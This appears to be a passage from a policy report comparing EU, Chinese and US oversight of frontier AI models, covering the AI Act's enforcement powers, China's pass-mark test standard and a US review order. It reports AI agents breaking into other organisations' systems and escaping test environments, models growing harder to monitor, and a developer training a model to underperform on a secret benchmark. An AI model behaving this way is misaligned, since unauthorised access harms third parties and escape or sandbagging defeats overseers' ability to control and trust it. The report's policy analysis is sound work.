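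The developer also selects the safeguards. They must withstand deliberate attack, and the developer must test them to the extent that its case for release relies on them. The Code lists examples, such as filters on requests and gradual release, but requires none of them.

A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. This applies even if a rival has released a less safe model, so Anthropic remained bound by this commitment after it withdrew its own unconditional promise in February 2026. But the signatory itself decides which risks are acceptable, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI points out in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

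The AI Office has no say in the decision at this point. By the day of release, the developer must send it a Model Report that justifies the decision and states the conditions under which the justification would fail. If officials think the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later, so officials might not see the full case for Tern until three weeks after customers get the model. The AI Office's copy is redacted only where national security law requires it, and the public gets a summary at most.

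After release, the developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. A breach must be reported even if no one is hurt, unlike a loss of control under California's rule.

### Signatories, refusals and the complaint about engineering

According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. In the summer of 2025, the full signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. The first published list included no large Chinese developer.

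xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter but called the copyright provisions overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, so it has to find another way to comply and persuade the AI Office that its approach is adequate.

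Meta complains, among other things, that the Code intrudes on engineering, and the security appendix partly supports this. Article 55 sets a general duty, while the appendix specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security, rules on portable storage devices and the authentication of computers on the company network. Rules this detailed can easily become outdated as the technology changes.

However, a developer may replace any of those specific measures with another that achieves the same objective, and signing the Code is voluntary. The rest of the chapter mostly governs how carefully a company tests and what it writes down. Much of this was already in the companies' own frameworks, and Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the Code's measures with existing company practice in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*. *How the EU's Code of Practice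 Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that the Code would move companies towards safer habits. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, treated the Code as a minimum standard that might shape expectations elsewhere.

Meta's point about uncertainty is better. The Code repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state of the art", and defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. That standard changes whenever a researcher publishes a better test. Tern's developer could plan its evaluations in January and learn in June that officials considered them out of date. A fixed list of tests would be easier to follow, but it would probably miss more dangers in models that change every few months.

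### The AI Office's powers over a developer's judgement

The opposite objection is that developers assess their own work. In November 2026, three advocacy groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) says the Code calls for measurable tiers and limits on unacceptable risk but gives too little guidance on how to implement them.

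The developer's judgement is provisional, because since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting largely through the AI Office, has had four powers to challenge it.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company that provides a general-purpose AI model to hand over documents and any other information needed to check compliance. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to make such a request.

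Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult a board of the member states' representatives. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request new safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before making a request, officials may negotiate with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

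The Commission's fourth power is to fine developers. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act, withholding information or access, or failing to carry out a requested measure. If Tern's developer had a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. The developer gets a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

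These powers answer much of the objection. Even if a company kept every promise in its framework, the AI Office could judge its tiers too lax for the risk and fine it under Article 55. The weakness is that nobody has defined "acceptable" risk. If Tern's developer tolerates a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and an official thinks the limit should be one in 10,000, the official has no statute, standard or precedent to cite for that limit, and a court might hesitate to uphold a fine based on it. Officials will probably win cases about poor testing or missing evidence more easily than cases about how much risk is acceptable.

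Insiders can help the AI Office decide what to investigate. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The complaints tool for the general public doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which the Commission still describes as its "first tool of choice".

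The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't joined the informal dialogues.

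By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

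In October the Commission asked the two companies how many break-ins there had been, whether they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission received the answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission hasn't fined either company or ordered it to withdraw a model.

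Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the main legal difficulty as whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers contest the Commission's authority on that ground. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if the model gets out and affects the EU market.

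On that reading, the duty to prevent an escape would begin only once the escape had happened. The Commission has a better argument in the wording of Article 55, which extends the duty to assess systemic risks to those that may stem from a model's "development". People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies also promised in the Code to assess risks throughout development. A voluntary code can't extend the statute, but the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. If the courts side with the companies, the AI Office will have little authority over the stage at which these incidents occurred.

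The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, changed little of this. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Commission's updated text of the Act shows no change to the four powers over general-purpose models. One amendment extended the AI Office's supervision to products that a developer builds on its own model. If Tern's developer sold a security assistant based on Tern, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the assistant. If another firm built the assistant, a national authority would usually supervise it, and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

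### Staff and access to models

On paper, the AI Office can get more access to a developer's work than CAISI can, because it can fine a company that refuses. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 is broad enough to cover versions of a model without safeguards, though the article doesn't expressly mention them.

Whether it can use that access well is much less certain. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, but only one of its units worked on AI safety, and others promoted research and industry. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and sought bids for technical help, including for evaluating agents. It also has the panel of independent scientists, whose members include Bengio. The Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September 2026, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For now,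 officials can read a developer's reasoning critically and ask well-informed questions, but they probably can't repeat many of the developer's tests.

The AI Office also has little time. The Code treats 20 business days as a reasonable period for developers to evaluate most risks themselves, and developers already know the model. If the AI Office began testing Tern for hacking on the day of release, customers would have had it for at least a month before officials reached a view. The exchange over the summer's break-ins took longer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before the Commission received the companies' answers about incidents in July. The EU also faces political pressure, since President Trump accuses it of using its technology laws to target American firms.

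The open letter asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report, including evaluation results and computation use. An official who doubts that Tern's safeguards fail only 1% of the time can already demand the records behind that figure and reject a poor explanation. To show that the true figure is 10%, the AI Office would need enough testers of its own to finish before the next model replaces Tern.

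## China's numerical test requirements for generative AI

Chinese regulators have fixed numbers to compare a model's results with, which the EU's AI Office lacks. A company must assess a chatbot before launching it to the Chinese public, and the national standard sets a pass mark of 90% acceptable answers. Most of the standard's list of what counts as unacceptable concerns politics, discrimination and private rights. None of the tests measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control.

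### Assessment and filing before launch

Seven Chinese central government bodies jointly issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithm with the authorities. That wording is broad enough to cover almost any chatbot that can discuss the news. Companies that build or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt, so the developer of Tern could run it in-house indefinitely without filing anything.

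The Interim Measures contain no tests. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the tests in February 2024. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003, requires companies to submit an assessment report when they file. A company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment and for its legality must all sign the report.

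A company that misses a requirement has to explain why, and it can argue that another measure achieves the same effect or describe how it plans to comply later. The report then concludes that the company has "partially met" the requirements. TC260-003 requires officials neither to reject such a report nor to accept it.

GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard based on TC260-003, came into force in November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process, so a company that needs to file has good reason to treat it as compulsory. About forty organisations drafted it, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The state issued the test, but companies that take it helped to write it. Hadfield and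 Clark dislike international standards committees partly for the same reason.

### The list of risks and the pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to spreading pornography or false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
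- seven infringements of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy;
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which matter mainly in sensitive services such as medical advice.

The tests then use these numbers:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
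| Filtered training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| The model's answers, checked by hand and again by software | 1,000 questions each time, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable each time |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
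| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers appear in the main text of the national standard. The other figures are in an appendix marked "for reference", although TC260-003 had put all the pass marks in its main text. CSET, which translated both documents, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

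The 90% pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any other program has edited it, so a company can't reach it just by putting a filter between the model and the user. The limit on unnecessary refusals also prevents a company from training the model to refuse nearly everything, which would otherwise work because a refusal ordinarily contains none of the 31 risks. The questions a model should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a general chatbot has to answer some political questions in a way the state accepts.

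### Tern takes the test

Suppose a Chinese company had built Tern and wanted to offer it as a public chatbot. Reviewers check 1,000 answers by hand and accept 930. Software checks another 1,000 and accepts 915. Both results are above the minimum of 900, so Tern passes this part. It also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285.

But Tern refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, and the maximum is 15. A model has to achieve every expected result in this part of the assessment, so Tern fails for being too cautious. After the engineers retrain it, Tern refuses 12 of the harmless questions and 286 of the harmful ones, and it passes.

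Tern could have been able to take over all ten of its developer's test networks, and the result would have been the same.

Chance also affects whether a model near the 90% pass mark passes. If a model answers 89% of all questions acceptably, a random sample of 1,000 will still produce 900 or more acceptable answers about one time in six. The standard doesn't limit how many samples a company may draw.

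### What the company and the officials decide

The company writes the questions. It needs at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14:

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130

The company can spread the remaining 870 questions in the bank over the list as it likes. It also writes the criteria for judging an answer and chooses the software that does the second check. It can choose how to reach 90%, for example by filtering the training data more strictly, training the model further on safe answers, or both.

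Because companies choose their own test questions, the same pass mark can be much harder for one company to meet than for another. Suppose one company fills its question bank with the most effective jailbreaks its staff can find and scores 88%, while a rival asks blunt questions and scores 97%. The first company fails and the second passes, even if the first company's model would have scored higher than its rival's on either set of questions.

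A company can also train its model on the test questions. The standard suggests collecting questions that make the model produce risky answers, using them to improve it, and then testing it again. This is sensible engineering, but nothing requires the company to keep those questions out of the assessment. If some of them are included, a high score may be partly due to the model having learned those particular questions. The appendix recommends updating the question banks at least once a month, which helps only if the new questions are really different.

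Officials can correct for some of this. Companies file through the CAC's local offices, and under Article 19 of the Interim Measures they must cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and provide technical help. The standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, who could run the same tests with questions the company has never seen. No rule limits which questions an official may ask or sets how many bad answers the official must tolerate, so a company can't be sure that reaching the published pass mark will be enough.

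If a company breaks the Interim Measures and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. That gives officials more direct control over a public chatbot than California's Attorney General has under SB 53.

### Weapons and loss of control

In TC260-003, the committee told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The 2025 national standard drops the passage. One of the 31 risks, "other content prohibited by laws", could cover instructions for a weapon, but companies do not have to include a question about weapons in their question banks.

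*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control over politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argues that regulators have written the Communist Party's system of information control into what they call AI safety standards.

The pass marks wouldn't suit tests for catastrophic risks. A model that refuses 95% of 300 harmful questions answers 15 of them. A government may be able to tolerate 15 offensive jokes, but even one accurate set of instructions for spreading a pathogen could be unacceptable.

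TC260 deals with extreme risks in a separate series of AI Safety Governance Frameworks, released every September since 2024. The first version included a scenario in which a future AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power, according to a Reuters report published as NDTV's *Explained*. The 2025 version recommends that developers keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets, and it recommends "circuit breakers" for stopping a system in an extreme situation. Sheehan and Singer stress that the 2025 version isn't binding.

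The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has started to show signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that people might be unable to foresee or control the technology's speed and direction. The framework still calls innovation the first priority. A new appendix covers agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng says the framework "is not mandatory" but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

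In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy on agents that comes closer to an obligation. It requires developers to improve their ability to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and it names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. However, developers are much less likely to fail a requirement to improve than one to score 90%. The Cybersecurity Law, which ranks above all these documents, gained a clause on AI in its latest revision, but the newsletter AI Safety in China found that the clause added no new legal requirements.

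This may change soon, as China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first in the world. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its frameworks into binding rules much faster than the United States would. Some standards for labelling AI-generated content grew out of the first framework and took effect within about a year of it.

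### Clear targets and the evidence from Chinese models

Fixed numbers do make it clear what companies must prepare. Article 17 requires a security assessment but does not describe one, and SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, credits TC260-003 with setting a clear standard for it. A small company with no safety department can count its questions, run the samples and see whether it has passed, and an official can check the count. By contrast, a developer in Europe may have to guess which methods the AI Office will consider state of the art.

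The numbers are less useful for comparing models, because each company writes its own questions. A common set of questions would solve that problem. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have started building a safety benchmark for large models, and that their concerns include data leaks and false answers. Another state-backed testing body has already extended its benchmark to frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. If regulators kept the questions secret and changed them often, companies would also find it harder to train to the test.

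The more serious problem is that companies and officials may concentrate on what the standard counts, and there is some evidence that other risks are neglected. According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, which is behaviour that nothing in the standard's question banks is designed to detect.

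The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave a failing grade to DeepSeek, one of the companies that helped draft the national standard. This is weak evidence against the Chinese approach, because the index grades companies on matters such as risk assessment and governance, which the standard barely addresses, and the other two failing companies were xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. But it shows that a company can help write a detailed national safety test and still do badly on the risks the test leaves out.

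For those risks, Chinese developers still make most of the decisions. Many also publish their models' files, so others can modify and redistribute the models with little oversight, as The Standard notes. Anyone who downloads such a model can try to train away its refusals, however well it scored on tests before launch.

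## Voluntary federal review of new models in the United States

The main federal test for new models in the United States is secret, and no developer has to take it. China, by contrast, publishes its pass marks and requires a company to report its results before it launches a public chatbot. President Trump told officials to create the US test in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. Executive orders instruct government agencies, and this one places no duty on developers. Several developers also have voluntary testing agreements with CAISI, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September.

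### What the order assigns to the government

Section 3 of the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) calls for a classified process to measure how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The order doesn't name the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, among those the director must consult for this decision.

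Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get it early. Partners might include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use a model like Tern to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers could use it too.

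Under the order, the 30 days end at a model's release to the trusted partners. News reports often describe them as ending at public release, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) does. The difference would matter for a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which went to selected organisations in April and whose ability to exploit software flaws alarmed officials. If the 30 days ended at public release, the government might start its review after dozens of companies already had the model. The order doesn't specify what happens if a developer skips the partners and sells to everyone at once.

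Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The NSA therefore sets one capability threshold, which determines which models the scheme covers. Officials also choose the test. They consider only harm from hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't meet the order's description. The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, which safeguards to build, whether the evidence is sufficient and when to release the model.

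Developers tie safeguards to their own capability thresholds, but the order requires none when a model reaches the NSA's. Suppose the secret threshold is taking over seven of ten test networks, and Tern takes over eight. Officials could study Tern for 30 days and conclude that releasing it would be reckless, and the developer could still release it the next day without breaking the order. The developer could also have refused to let officials study it at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

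### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. According to Lawfare, the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump and was formerly his "AI czar", had all spoken to the president since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

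Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that federal review could slow them down. He also feared that the voluntary process would work as a licensing regime in practice, and that a later administration might make it compulsory (Fortune, 2026, citing Politico). Semafor reported that opponents of the order had allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff, while OpenAI supported it. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to sign it.

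Some officials wanted the review to be mandatory. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured its voluntary status and the 30-day window, and he and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the clause against licensing. Axios describes the cancelled version as stricter.

Section 3 of the unsigned May draft, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, differs from the final version in only one important way. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30. The scheme was already voluntary, the NSA's director set a classified threshold, and the clause against licensing had the same wording. So the opponents of compulsory review had won their main point before the ceremony was cancelled, and the time for testing was cut after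 the last-minute calls.

The cut from 90 calendar days to 30 still matters. It leaves officials about 21 working days instead of about 64. The EU's Code suggests roughly 21 working days for most of a developer's own tests, but officials new to Tern would probably need longer, especially if they wanted to repeat their tests after the developer had fixed something. Companies had pushed for 14 calendar days, or 10 working days, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

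The companies had a reasonable complaint about the 90-day review, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 50 days after news broke that it had scrapped the previous version, so a model could be replaced before its review ended. An industry source also asked whether a developer could let allied governments test a model while the US government was reviewing it.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic welcomed the signed order. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block releases that threatened national security.

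### The framework that companies saw and the public did not

The Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, dates the edits to late July. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that the same companies had not yet seen the framework's details. Both accounts could be right if the companies had read the draft but not the finished text.

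The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete and presented it to companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms also attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even those companies have largely had to rely on memory.

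Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports these terms:

- A covered model is closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- Open models, whose files anyone can download, fall outside it.
- Officials keep submitted models in high-security environments and log who uses them.
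- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. This lets officials test something close to what customers will get, but it leaves little time to change the model if they find a fault.

Another reported term limits employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*) takes this to mean a company might have to restrict its own staff's use of an unreleased model. That would be a significant new control, since most other rules barely cover internal use. But the limit may apply only to government employees, because the order calls for protection against insider risk while the government has access.

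A later Axios *Scoop* (September 2026) found that the framework had no process for reporting incidents to the public. One source described its definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Companies also still didn't know whom to contact or who would review their models.

The White House has given little explanation for keeping the framework private. The order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Officials had told companies to expect a public event in August, but the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

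Smaller developers complained that they couldn't decide whether to volunteer for a process they hadn't seen, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that firms left out of the briefing might not opt in as a result. Open models fall outside the review, and Nolan explains that their developers worry customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some companies don't know whether they could choose to submit an open model.

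The exemption for open models is also hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can't recall published files, so a review before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one. A voluntary American review would probably never have covered the Chinese developers that publish many of the strongest open models, but it could have covered American developers of open models.

### A threshold that outsiders cannot read

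There is a good case for classifying the benchmark. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train Tern to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, without making it any worse at other hacking. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the tasks which weaknesses worried the NSA.

But that argument is much stronger for the tasks than for the rest of the scheme. Officials could publish who reviews a model, what they do with the results and roughly what kind of ability triggers a review without revealing any of the tasks. Without those details, a journalist or member of Congress can't tell whether a dangerous model wasn't reviewed because it fell below the threshold, because its developer declined to take part, or because an official made an exception.

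The companies' role in the drafting makes this worse. Officials should consult the firms that may have to follow a rule. But when a federal agency makes a binding rule, it normally publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone and answers the main objections. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the NSA's classified criteria won't go through that process. Nobody outside the process can see what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked for, or whether they got it. Companies also helped draft China's national standard, but a competitor can at least read it and object.

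The reports concern edits to the framework, not to the NSA's threshold, so the companies may have shaped the terms of access without influencing how much hacking ability brings a model under review. The terms still matter, because three large companies could easily agree on security rules that a smaller rival can't afford.

Secrecy can also hurt developers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, warned that an administration could use security as a pretext to block or handicap a model for political reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A licensing law would normally give a rejected developer reasons and a right to appeal. Under the order, officials can't formally reject a model, so a developer that meets informal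 resistance has no decision to appeal, and the order creates no rights it could enforce in court.

Companies may feel less free to decline review because of what else the government might do. Weeks after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. OpenAI and Anthropic complained of inconsistent reviews and hoped the framework would make them more predictable, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a significant say, modelled on the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 was released in July, and Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a hacking model.

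### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI had been testing models long before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk). On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to The AI Tea's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*.

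The agreements can give CAISI's staff a version of a model with reduced safeguards, which the public never gets. The staff could compare it with the version on sale to see how much the safeguards block. The 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release.

CAISI can't make a developer sign an agreement, fix a fault or delay a launch. If its staff found that a simple jailbreak bypassed all of a new model's safeguards, they could warn the developer, but the developer could still launch the model days later. A company might well listen, because the testers work for a government that can hurt it in other ways and because ignoring the warning would look very bad if an attack followed. But that influence depends on someone being able to find out about the warning.

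The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. But CAISI published some of its reviews until June 2026, when administration officials told it to pause publication while they carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was expected to keep testing models for the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

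CAISI has no power to compel anyone, so publishing its findings was probably its strongest means of influence. A hospital can refuse to buy a model after reading a bad report, and a state attorney general can compare the report with the developer's claims. CAISI can now give its findings only to the developer and other officials, who may do nothing with them.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

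After AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems over the summer, Trump invited industry leaders to the White House. He and they signed a one-page "Accord on Super Intelligence", "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

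Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems;
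- an independent external auditor that assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the process and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could create legal problems, since plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or means of enforcement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's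 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The audits could add the most, but the accord doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, 2026). Under the accord, auditors would only assess whether a company's controls work. If Tern's developer set its classifier to stop 900 of every 1,000 hostile requests and the classifier did so, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was working, but the developer would still have been the one to decide that 900 was enough.

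A publicly traded company also hires its own financial auditor, but that auditor must apply accounting rules the company didn't write and answers to a regulator that can punish bad work. AI auditing has no comparable rules or regulator yet. California has passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so the states may supply some of what the accord lacks.

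On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to follow up on the accord and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its other leaders. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory might risk a lawsuit if it falsely advertised its audits, but the risk would be lower if it hired an undemanding auditor and was honest about it.

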